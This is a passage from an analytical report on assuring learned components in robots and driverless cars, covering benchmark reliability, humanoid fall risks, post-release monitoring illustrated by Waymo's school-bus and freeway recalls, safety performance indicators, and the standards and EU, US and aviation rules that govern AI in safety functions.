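Success rates vary greatly with the test. *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) includes results for π0.5, a well-known VLA model, on two collections of robot tasks, LIBERO and RoboCasa, after the same small amount of extra training. The model succeeded 96.9% of the time on LIBERO but 41.4% on RoboCasa, and 21.5% on RoboCasa's pick-and-place tasks. A safety case that quoted only the LIBERO result would be very misleading.

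Models do worse without extra training for the task. In the RoboLab simulation, π0.5 completed 13.5% of complex tasks, although it scored 0.44 out of 1 with partial credit for completed steps. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (October 2026) tested five models of different designs, and none succeeded more than 30% of the time on any task. Success fell below 20% when the object was hidden or covered, and to zero when it was inside a container. The researchers consider the container test too unlike the training data to be informative.

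The five models also failed in very similar ways. The researchers suspect this is because all five had their final training on the same collection of robot recordings, DROID. If they are right, a developer who used two of these models to check each other would gain much less than they might expect from models with different designs.

Results from real robots usually come from small samples. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) reports more than 800 trials of 90 seconds each, which took over 20 hours of robot time but were divided among seven models. One was ACT, a small baseline that is not a VLA model. It succeeded in 9 of 50 trials (18%) in familiar conditions and 3 of 40 (8%) in unfamiliar ones. With so few trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 31% in familiar conditions and from 2% to 20% in unfamiliar ones, so the difference may be due to chance.

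These figures don't show what happens when a robot fails. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes that benchmarks for general-purpose robots measure how well skills carry over to new conditions, not repeatability, speed or safety. It also summarizes earlier findings that are useful to testers. Robots are usually more sensitive to the camera's viewpoint and the starting positions of the robot and objects than to lighting or background, so a knocked camera may affect performance more than a repainted wall.

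*The case for physical AI safety*, another forum post, estimates that current models would fail at least 20% of the time if deployed now. It argues that these failures are mainly a commercial problem, because nobody will buy such a robot, and that the greater danger is a model that does very well in tests and then causes unexpected harm. The point about tests is a good one, but the claim that nobody will buy unreliable robots is probably too optimistic, since people do buy machines that need constant supervision, including cars with Tesla's Full Self-Driving.

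Performance is much better on a familiar job. Știrile ProTV reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5, running on Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid robot, succeeded in 96% of attempts to pick up and pack car parts in tests at Mercedes-Benz.

### What 99% success would mean

The essay *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, AI Policy Perspectives, 2026) treats reliability as the core need, because people can only use a robot whose behaviour they can predict. It accepts that acting as intended 99% of the time is a technical feat, but points out that a robot making 10,000 movements a day would then make 100 mistakes, which could be expensive in a factory and deadly in a hospital.

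The mistakes also add up within a single task. If a robot needs 50 movements to make a bed, gets each one right 99% of the time and can't correct itself, it will finish the bed without a mistake only about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰).

Most mistakes are harmless, so a safety case needs to know what share *q* of them is dangerous. Suppose the robot works 20 hours a day, which means 500 movements an hour, and its owner accepts one dangerous failure in a million hours, as for the cart. That is one in 500 million movements:

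0.01 × q ≤ 1/500,000,000

q ≤ 0.0000002

Only one mistake in five million may be dangerous. Raising the success rate to 99.9% relaxes this limit to one in 500,000, which is still very strict. A better model alone is unlikely to meet it. Making mistakes harmless, for instance by using arms too weak to injure anyone, would help far more.

### A walking robot can't simply switch off

The cart can stop safely by switching off its motors, but a two-legged robot falls over if it loses power. ISO, the international standards body, is drafting safety requirements for industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These include humanoids, four-legged robots and robots that balance on wheels.

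A fall can be violent. If a robot of height *L* topples like a plank, pivoting at its feet, its head reaches the floor at

v = √(3gL)

where *g* is 9.8 m/s². For a robot 1.7 metres tall, that is about 7 metres per second, nearly five times the cart's top speed. A robot whose joints go limp would crumple and probably land more slowly, but anyone within reach of the fall is still in danger.

The alternatives to cutting the robot's power all have drawbacks. If the robot locks its joints, it becomes rigid and can topple. To keep balancing, it needs power and control, which may have just failed. Kneeling or sitting down takes time, working motors and a clear patch of floor. The best choice depends on the fault and on where people are standing, so the fallback may depend on perception, as it did when the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian.

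A humanoid robot may still be unsafe after it falls. *All alone with a robot*, an opinion column in Mint, describes one that lost its remote connection during a demonstration at the World Robot Conference 2026 in Beijing. The robot collapsed on its back and kept moving, and staff had to pin it down to switch it off.

Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies published since 2021. Researchers are working on control systems that can cope with hardware faults and falls, but he found that key safety standards have not kept up with the technology. According to BSI's copy of the proposal for the new ISO standard, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing machines, the one for industrial robots leaves out the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, which covers service robots, doesn't apply to industrial sites.

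The new standard, ISO 25785-1, was a working draft in June 2025, according to *ISO/WD 25785-1*, a page from the Serbian standards body ISS. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, gives a three-year timeline starting in July 2025, which would put publication around mid-2028. The German standards body DIN lists a project, begun in January 2026, to adopt the standard in Europe. ISO's page lists the text as a committee draft, so it can still change considerably.

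Rachman and colleagues cite a projection that about 82,000 humanoid robots will ship in 2026, up from roughly 2,500 in 2024. Even when finished, the standard will apply only in workplaces that bar or restrict public access. It won't cover the care-home helpers that Rachman and colleagues imagine for 2036, or robots whose speed and direction a person controls entirely. A second part, on fitting the robots into a particular workplace, is to follow.

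A different international standard for walking robots is already out. The Russian technology site iXBT reports that it sets common tests on stairs, slopes and obstacles. These tests measure performance, and a robot that climbs stairs well may still hurt someone when it falls.

### Broader training and a separate checker

The main argument for one large model is that nobody can write a rule for every rare situation, but a model trained on very varied data may respond sensibly to situations that were not in its training data. Separate parts can also lose information when they pass results to each other. In Tempe, the software discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions whenever her label changed, and a model that doesn't pass labels between parts need not have that fault. But investigators found the fault by tracing how the labels changed, and a single model might leave them much less to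 examine.

Broader training appears to help robot models handle unfamiliar objects. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) compares VLAct, a robot model with additional pre-training, with a similar model without it. On long tasks with unfamiliar objects, VLAct scored 82.5% and the other model 47.5%, with partial credit for completed steps. On tasks that need two arms, VLAct succeeded 72% of the time and the other model 44%. VLAct's developers ran these tests themselves, on real robots but with only ten runs per task.

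The gain is large enough to take seriously, but it concerns picking up unfamiliar objects, such as a toy chicken or a pepper. It doesn't show that the robot better handles rare dangers, such as a child reaching for the same object. To support that claim, developers would need tests that include unfamiliar hazards and count injuries or near misses.

The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that public evidence about end-to-end driving models still consists mostly of benchmark performance, and that mathematical proofs about them are much less developed. It concludes that a practical system will probably need a separate mechanism to constrain or monitor the learned planner, which developers can add without giving up end-to-end learning.

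An end-to-end model may not output a list of objects that ordinary code could use to check a planned path, so the checker may need its own perception. The survey makes a good case for such checkers but doesn't establish how many crashes they would prevent.

In a home or a care home, a simple checker can limit how fast a robot's arm moves and how hard it pushes, which deals with many collisions. Those limits don't make it safe to follow the instruction that opens Rachman and colleagues' essay, "Run me a bath—nice and toasty." A robot could do that slowly and gently, without touching anyone, and still scald the resident. A thermostat on the tap would prevent this, but only if someone had identified hot water as a hazard before the robot arrived.

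## Monitoring, updates and failed fixes after release

The safety case that a team writes before release describes one version of the software in one environment, and both can change afterwards. In the illustrative warehouse, the lamps get dimmer, a new rack creates a blind corner, and more temporary staff walk the aisles before Christmas. Any of these can make an assumption in the safety case false, even if the cart hasn't changed. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, add that requirements change over time and that new technology can enter the surrounding system.

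Engineers also retrain the cart's detector to fix a fault or to prepare it for a new site. Retraining can change a model's behaviour even if its test score stays the same, so the old evidence may not apply to the new detector.

### Monthly updates and the 600,000 encounters

To rely on the detector alone, the warehouse team needs 600,000 hazardous encounters without a miss, which takes about 3 million robot-hours. A fleet of 1,000 robots running without pause would need 3,000 hours, or 125 days.

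Suppose the team installs a retrained detector every month and restarts the count each time. In 30 days the fleet runs for 720,000 hours and has 144,000 hazardous encounters. A month without a miss then supports a claim that the miss rate is at most 21 in a million (3/144,000), which is about four times the limit. Even after ten years without a miss, the team would still lack the evidence it needs about the detector in use. To collect that evidence within a month, it would need about 4,200 robots.

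Updating less often would help, but known faults would stay in the carts for longer. A better option is to require less of the detector by backing it up with a laser scanner. If the scanner stops the cart in 99 of every 100 encounters the detector misses, the detector needs only 6,000 encounters without a miss, which 1,000 carts would accumulate in 30 hours. Retraining the detector doesn't change the scanner, so the evidence for the scanner remains valid.

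### When old evidence still counts

Starting from zero is often too strict. If the team only changes the colour of the cart's warning light, it can keep the detector's record. After a larger change, it needs grounds for believing the new version is no worse than the old one.

Regression tests repeat earlier tests on a new version to check that what worked before still works. Suppose the carts stored the camera pictures from all 600,000 encounters. The team could run the new detector on those pictures, and if it missed nobody, the zero-failure formula would give the same limit as before.

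Replaying the recordings is a valid test of the new detector only if the developers didn't train it on them or use them to choose it. They will be tempted to, because the recordings are probably the best training data they have. The recordings also predate recent changes to the warehouse, so replaying them can't test how the new detector handles a rack that arrived last week. Replay is much less useful for a new route planner or an end-to-end model, because these change how the machine moves and therefore what its camera sees.

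The team could also release the new detector in stages, starting with 50 carts for a week. Those carts would have about 1,680 hazardous encounters. If the new detector misses one person in 100, the team will see about 17 misses and can stop the release. But if it misses 50 in a million, ten times the limit for a detector working alone, the chance of seeing at least one miss is only 8%. Staged release can therefore find faults that cause frequent misses before they reach every cart, but it provides little evidence about faults that cause rare ones.

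Small doubts about each update also add up. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that the original detector meets its limit and, for each update, 98% confident that it made the detector no worse. In the worst case, the assessor's confidence drops to 93% after one update and 71% after twelve. The team therefore has to keep adding new evidence to maintain the original level of confidence.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

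Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car crossed in front of the bus, near students getting off, and continued down the other side past the stop arm.

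NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought other such incidents were likely. By the time of the recall, the Austin school district had reported 19 incidents since the start of the school year, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was reportedly still in the road. Atlanta's public schools reported six incidents.

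Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed not to hold up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path.

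The features for priority vehicles predated the August release, and Waymo says they had not caused this behaviour before. This weakens any argument that a change was too small to matter. A team that tested only the new prediction method might have found that it worked well, because the fault appeared only when older features used its output.

Waymo didn't deploy the release broadly until mid-September, and the first event it links to the fault happened on 22 September. So if the company used the weeks before broad deployment for a staged rollout, the early stages did not expose the fault.

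The public documents don't show whether a learned component was at fault. Companies often use learned models to predict how other road users will move, but Waymo didn't say in its report whether the change involved a new model, new training data or ordinary code.

This fault also may not explain every incident. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* reports that the city's six cases happened "since May". Any that happened before the August release must have had another cause.

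Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while analysing a rise in such events. On 30 October a company committee decided not to wait for the next regular release, and Waymo installed the fix in stages between 5 and 17 November. Waymo decided on 2 December to recall 3,067 vehicles and filed the recall on 10 December. Every vehicle already had the new software, so none had to go to a garage. Waymo reported 12 citations and no collisions related to the fault.

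Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told KSAT that the updates had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers" around school buses.

### Violations after the fix

CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* quotes the Austin district as saying that Waymo received a 20th citation after the company said it had fixed the software. According to The Robot Report, the district had already complained that five incidents happened after Waymo told it about software updates. Some of the cars involved may not yet have received the fix, because the rollout took almost two weeks.

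The November update can't explain everything that went wrong later. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus that was picking up students. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a question to a remote assistance agent in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

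In this case the car had stopped, but it then passed the bus because a remote worker gave it a wrong answer. A safety case that relies on remote staff therefore needs evidence of how often they answer wrongly, just as it needs a miss rate for the detector. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop, so matching human drivers would be a low standard in this situation.

The Austin district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 on school mornings. The January incident shows that at least one car was still driving in those hours.

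On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall fixed the problem. It said it did so because most of the incidents identified in its earlier investigation had happened after 17 November 2025. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) puts the number of vehicles at 2,895. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

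The fix didn't necessarily fail just because most incidents happened after it. The faulty release was in broad use for about two months, while the period after the fix lasted almost a year, and Waymo was driving about twice as many miles a week by the spring of 2026. The number of violations per stopped school bus would be more useful. NHTSA asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) how many stopped school buses each car had encountered and exactly which software version was running in each incident. NHTSA's notice of the recall query doesn't give the number of buses or the exact software versions.

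Waymo's reply is fairly good evidence of an improvement. Waymo linked 12 citations from a seven-week period in autumn 2025 to the fault. At that rate, it would have received more than 30 in the roughly 20 school weeks between the start of April and early November 2026. Receiving none is very unlikely to be luck if schools and police were still reporting violations in the same way.

But citations don't capture every violation. Waymo found the event of 22 September through its own monitoring, and it didn't lead to a citation. The timing also suggests that the November update wasn't enough. If citations roughly track incidents, most of the later violations happened in about the first four months after that update, and Waymo's later changes probably ended them.

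### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo had a similar problem with roadworks. In an earlier investigation, which closed in July 2025, NHTSA had noted that Waymo's cars sometimes entered construction zones, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Waymo began offering freeway rides that November.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says that Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times the following April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it learned about closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

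Waymo restricted freeway driving again and in June recalled 3,871 vehicles. Between 16 and 29 June it installed new software meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow the car when it might be inside one. It began returning to freeways on 25 June.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. A day later, another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV acted because the incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar ones in May. The ban covers driverless testing too and will stay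 in place until Waymo shows that its corrections work.

Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market but continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, according to Kelety (2026) in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. The company says the recent construction-zone events caused no collisions or injuries. On 19 November it filed another recall over closed freeway lanes and was still working on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. A second recall that day, which followed a collision, concerned officers directing traffic by hand.

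The June fix didn't eliminate the hazard. It may have prevented many incidents, but nobody outside Waymo can tell without knowing how many closures its cars handled correctly. Waymo's much lower rate of injury crashes doesn't show how well the fix worked either, because that comparison leaves out freeways.

These incidents also show how failures cluster in a fleet. A human driver who misreads a row of cones makes one mistake, but Waymo's cars run much the same software, and seven of them made a similar mistake on one day. Seven cars at the same closure provide much less information about the failure rate than seven cars at different closures.

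Waymo responded to flooded roads by narrowing its cars' operating domain. On 20 April 2026, an empty car on a 40 mph road detected water that might have been too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo that same day restricted its cars at times and places with a higher risk of such floods, and later recalled 3,791 vehicles. Such a restriction is much quicker than retraining and leaves the software unchanged, so the old evidence still applies. But it depends on predicting where the floods will be. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, so the first restriction apparently wasn't enough.

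### Safety performance indicators

A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measurement with a threshold that belongs to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt. The idea comes from UL 4600. Figures such as the number of trips completed or customer wait times aren't SPIs because they don't test a safety claim.

Herd and Heinemann distinguish lagging indicators, such as accidents, from leading indicators, such as low-confidence detections, which can reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt. A useful leading indicator would be the number of illegal passes per thousand stopped school buses.

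A team also needs to decide in advance what it will do when an SPI crosses its threshold. Waymo's monitoring detected the school-bus problem, but eight weeks passed between the first known event and the end of the rollout. In the freeway case, the company restricted its cars the day after the May incidents. A safety case could have stated beforehand what response a given rate of school-bus violations required.

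The illustrative cart's laser scanner provides a convenient SPI. Each time the scanner stops the cart for something the detector hasn't reported, staff can check the pictures to see whether it was a person. This counts the detector's misses without waiting for a collision, although it omits people whom the scanner also misses.

Counting misses can show that a detector has got worse only if the fleet is large enough. A detector exactly at the limit of 500 misses in a million would miss about 72 people a month across 1,000 robots running without pause, so a rise to 150 would be obvious. The same detector would miss about one person a month across twenty carts that each run for 5,000 hours a year. If it missed two, the team couldn't tell whether it had got worse.

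### Updating confidence while the machine runs

Herd and Heinemann propose a way to turn SPI results into a running measure of confidence in a claim. They use subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, which add up to 1. With *r* observations in favour and *s* against,

b = r / (r + s + 2)

d = s / (r + s + 2)

u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

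With no observations, the opinion is all uncertainty. As observations accumulate, the uncertainty shrinks.

The example is a learned detector for traffic cones at roadworks. In tests before deployment, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106. While the simulated car drives, a monitor checks the camera frames in groups of ten and counts a violation whenever the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones in a frame. Each group produces a new opinion, which updates the existing opinion about the detector in two steps.

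The method first adds the new evidence to the old. It then penalizes violations by moving some of the belief to disbelief, in proportion to how strongly the ten frames count against the claim. Herd and Heinemann include this penalty so that a violation has an immediate effect. With ordinary counting, two bad frames after thousands of good observations would hardly change the result.

Suppose two of the ten frames contain violations, which gives a disbelief of 2/12, or one-sixth. The simplest penalty that fits their description moves an equal share of the belief. The table uses that rule but leaves out the uncertainty they add because the test data may be imperfect.

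| Opinion | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| From tests before deployment | 0.956 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| From the ten new frames | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| After adding the evidence together | 0.955 | 0.044 | 0.001 |
| After the penalty | 0.796 | 0.203 | 0.001 |

One second of video, at ten frames a second, lowers the belief from 0.956 to 0.796. Under the same rule, the belief would need almost 900 groups without a violation, or about 15 minutes, to recover. Such a strong reaction is useful in an alarm but a problem in a long-run measure, because each good group counts for less as evidence accumulates, while a violation always removes the same share of belief. Belief in a detector with a small but steady rate of violations would eventually fall to nearly zero, even if that rate were acceptable.

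It is also unclear what a belief of 0.796 means. The starting figure is essentially the share of cones that the detector found, not confidence that the detector is good enough. A detector that finds 95.7% of cones in an enormous test certainly meets a requirement of 90% and fails one of 99%, but the calculated belief would be about 0.957 in both cases. The calculation also adds cones from the earlier tests to frames from the drive as if they were the same kind of observation.

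Herd and Heinemann suggest that a lasting drop in confidence could lead a team to add human supervision, exclude certain situations or retrain the model. If the team retrains, someone has to decide how much of the old opinion applies to the new model, and the update rule has no term for that.

They demonstrated the method only in a simulator. In their scenarios, belief fell when violations accumulated and rose when there were none, and a short night-time drive left more uncertainty, so the calculation behaved as designed. They didn't test whether a fall in belief predicts dangerous failures, or how many false alarms a fleet would get. They also assume that the groups of frames are independent, although a cone hidden in one group will often still be hidden in the next.

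The simulator also supplies the true position of every cone, so the monitor can immediately identify any that the detector misses. A car on a real freeway doesn't have this information. It would need another sensor that recognises cones, or people to check the recordings afterwards, when the car may already have driven into the closed lane.

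## What standards and regulators accept as evidence

The industry determines how much evidence a developer must produce for a learned component and who checks it. A warehouse cart, a robotaxi and a cockpit advisory system may contain similar neural networks, but their makers answer to different authorities. Makers work from both laws and voluntary standards, and they usually follow the standards because customers ask them to or because that is the easiest way to satisfy the law.

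### "Not recommended" above the lowest level

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic systems that people's safety depends on, and several industries have their own versions. IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels, or SILs. For safety functions that have to act often, SIL 1 allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and each higher level allows a tenth as many as the one below.

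*Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, from the chip maker Analog Devices, says that the 2010 edition marks AI as "not recommended" above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. The owner of the illustrative cart accepts at most one dangerous failure in a million hours, the limit for SIL 2. If the learned detector had to meet that limit alone, the developers would be using a technique that the standard advises against.

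"Not recommended" is weaker than a ban, because developers may still use the technique if they justify it and the assessor agrees. The entry in the standard also concerns AI that corrects faults, which is a narrower job than finding people. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) calls AI "previously forbidden" in an industry that follows IEC 61508. That overstates the standard's wording, but it may well describe the practice, since a maker with a conventional alternative has little reason to try to justify AI to an assessor.

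The committee for the rail software standard EN 50716 is just as cautious. According to iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, it plans an amendment that acknowledges the potential of machine learning, but only in areas that are not critical to safety.

### Code inspection and coverage in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 is the version of IEC 61508 for cars. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay and Queiroz (2017) examined how machine learning affects the standard's hazard analysis and software development process, and made recommendations in five areas. The mismatch they described between machine learning and the standard arises because ISO 26262 assumes that engineers write the software and other engineers can read it.

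*Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) concludes that some of the standard's requirements cannot apply to learned software. Its examples of conventional checks include code inspection and structural coverage, which measures how much of a program the tests have run. For example, running both branches of SMIRK's four-second rule for calling the detector requires a test on each side of the limit.

In a neural network, however, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can therefore reach 100% coverage. Full coverage thus provides almost no useful evidence about SMIRK's detector, although it is useful evidence for the system's four-second rule.

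*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) went through the software part of ISO 26262 requirement by requirement, adapted each one for supervised learning (training on labelled examples) and proposed new ones to fill gaps. Its conclusion described the understanding of safe machine learning as still at an early stage.

### Guidance that is not yet a set of requirements

In 2024, ISO and IEC published a more general document, the technical report TR 5469. It contains guidance, not requirements, so a maker can't claim to comply with it. The report covers AI inside a safety function, AI that helps engineers design one, and conventional safety functions, such as the cart's laser scanner, that guard a system containing AI.

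ISO/IEC's report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* covers methods that include testing the data, the model and the complete system, limiting what the AI may do, and switching to another system when something goes wrong. KAN, the German occupational safety body, writes in *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* that the report contains a wealth of information, including a method for AI that existing safety standards don't fit. Ladkin (2024) is less satisfied, and in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* calls it an open question how to verify learned subsystems in safety-critical uses.

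A successor, the TS 22440 series, will contain requirements as well as guidance, and BSI describes its scope as unchanged. According to ISO/IEC, Part 3, which covers examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Until the series is finished, an assessor judging the cart's detector has a list of sensible methods but no agreed point at which the evidence is sufficient.

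### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. Makers must comply from 20 January 2027, according to the safety equipment supplier Pilz (2023). The regulation would apply to the illustrative cart if its maker sold it in the EU.

Manufacturers may assess the conformity of most machinery themselves (Baker McKenzie, 2025). Six categories need an outside assessor. Four are mechanical, such as vehicle lifts, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. The other two concern "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". One covers separate safety components, and the other covers machines with such a system built in.

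On the cart, the words "ensuring safety functions" exclude a learned route planner and a detector that only makes the ride smoother while the laser scanner protects people. But if the safety case relies on the detector, its developers have to work out whether its behaviour is "self-evolving".

The regulation also requires self-evolving control systems to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space and to allow people to correct it at any time. If software makes safety-related decisions, the system must be able to record data about them, and the data must remain available for a year.

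European makers can usually show compliance by following harmonised standards, which the EU has recognised for that purpose. Until those standards appear, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised in May, makers should base their risk assessments on current technical standards and consider the state of science and technology. One candidate is ISO's (2021) technical report on machine learning in machinery. It explains how to include the hazards of machine learning in a risk assessment, but only for systems designed to act within specified limits.

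ISO 10218, revised in 2025, is the standard for industrial robots. One part covers the robot and the other covers its installation in a workplace. The standard would help with an arm mounted on the cart but not with the cart's driving. It requires safety functions to reach stated integrity or performance levels, so a learned detector that stopped the arm would also need a justified failure rate. Walking robots will come under ISO 25785-1, which is still a draft.

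### Is a frozen model "self-evolving"?

Engineers freeze the parameters of most learned components before release, then install the same file in every machine. The Machinery Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour", and the testing company Intertek (2025) explains that the term might cover only systems that keep learning in use, or these frozen models as well.

The wording favours the narrower meaning. If every trained model counted, the words "self-evolving behaviour" would add nothing to "machine learning". "Self-evolving" would also be an odd description of a detector that would give the same answer to the same picture ten years from now.

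The rule's purpose gives some support to the broader meaning. In a background paper on the reform, the European Commission listed doubts about whether manufacturers could fully assess the risks of machine learning before selling a product. This problem is worse if the model changes after sale, but it also exists for frozen models.

The narrower reading is better, but a maker who relies on it takes a legal risk, so it would be sensible to ask an outside assessor about it early in the project. Giving the safety function to the laser scanner avoids the question, which is another good reason to do so.

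Monthly retraining changes the detector, but engineers make each change and can test the new version before they install it. On the narrower reading, this isn't self-evolving behaviour. The team still has to show that each new detector is good enough.

### The AI Act's postponed dates

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets rules for high-risk systems on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these rules. According to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amending law is Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and entered into force on 27 July.

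Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or education, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into products covered by the safety laws in Section A of Annex I of the Act.

The second date no longer applies directly to machinery. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that machinery makers could have faced overlapping duties under the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, so the Omnibus moved machinery to Section B, where most of the high-risk rules don't apply directly. Section B already included cars and aircraft. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the Commission must instead write the relevant requirements into machinery law so that they apply from 2 August 2028.

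A maker of warehouse carts will therefore work under the Machinery Regulation for about eighteen months before detailed AI requirements take effect. Even then, a legal duty to use suitable data won't specify how many pictures of kneeling people the cart's developers need.

### Road vehicles before and after release

In December 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification (PAS) on AI in road vehicles. A PAS is more provisional than a full standard. Its contents list includes a clause on applying ISO 26262 when developing AI systems (ISO, 2024). Developers who follow the specification make a safety argument supported by requirements, data, tests and measures during operation. This deals with much of the mismatch that Salay and Queiroz described, because developers no longer have to treat a trained model as if someone had written it line by line.

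ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 are voluntary. Legal permission to sell a car is a separate matter, which the United States and Europe handle very differently.

American manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards. NHTSA doesn't approve cars before they go on sale, but it can investigate them afterwards, and manufacturers must recall vehicles with a safety defect. States can add conditions, such as the permits California requires for driverless cars. Within those limits, a company such as Waymo uses its own safety case to decide whether new software is ready.

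In Europe, a national authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. For fully automated vehicles, EU rules since 2022 require the manufacturer to document why the driving system is safe, and the authority checks this through audits and tests. The manufacturer must also report safety problems in use. When it updates the software, it must work out whether the change affects the approval and, if so, go back to the authority.

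Prior approval works best for problems that somebody can list in advance. An examiner who staged an encounter with a stopped school bus might have found the fault behind Waymo's 2025 recall, although the cars mishandled only some of their encounters with school buses. An examiner cannot find a failure that occurs once in 50 million miles, because nobody has driven the new version that far.

Recalls can deal with rare failures, but only after they have happened on public roads. The American approach has produced by far the better statistics on driverless cars, from Waymo's 271 million miles, but people on the road bore the risk while Waymo collected the data. A stronger arrangement would require an outside check before release, a gradual increase in the number of cars, and published failure rates.

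### Which uses aviation regulators exclude

Aviation authorities have some of the most detailed expectations for learned components, and they allow them in few places. Aircraft software has assurance levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where its effects would be minor. (Level E has no effect on safety.)

In a March 2024 concept paper, EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, said it would initially accept no supervised learning at levels A or B. It would accept unsupervised learning, in which the data have no labels, only at level D. EASA explained that it had little operating experience to go on, and that there was not yet an accepted way to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives.

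EASA's restriction seems right because it keeps learned components out of jobs where developers would have to make a claim they can't support. The usual target for level A is one failure in a billion hours, and no practical amount of testing could show that a component meets it.

EASA also classifies AI by who makes the decisions. At Level 1, the system helps a person, who decides and acts. At Level 2, it may act automatically, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3, it has full authority, with a remote supervisor or none. The illustrative cart is at Level 3, but the 2024 paper covers only Levels 1 and 2.

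### Data, generalisation and the operating domain

The central idea in EASA's approach is learning assurance. In ordinary software development, assurance means checking each step from a written requirement to the code. Learning assurance extends these checks to the data and the training process. Bezzecchi and his co-authors, who work for aircraft and equipment makers, describe what learning assurance requires of an applicant.

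Developers must define what makes their data complete, accurate and correctly labelled, then check the data against those definitions. They must be able to trace how they produced each version of the model. They test it on independent data that reflect the conditions of use, and examine how it responds to noise and unusual inputs. They must also show that converting the trained model for the aircraft's computer didn't make it worse.

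The most mathematical objective asks for a quantified bound on generalisation, meaning a limit on how much worse the model may do on new data than in its tests. Developers can combine large tests with theory to support one. A simple example uses the measured error R̂ on *n* independent test examples. With 95% confidence, the true error R(f) is at most

R(f) ≤ R̂ + √(ln 20 / (2n))

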